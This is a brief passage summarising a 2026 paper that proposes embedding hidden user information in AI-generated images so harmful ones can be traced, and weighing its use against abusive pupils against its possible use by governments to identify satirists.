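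*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes hiding information about the user in each generated image so that investigators can trace harmful ones. This could identify a pupil who makes sexual pictures of classmates, but a government with access to the tracing system could also use it to identify a satirist.
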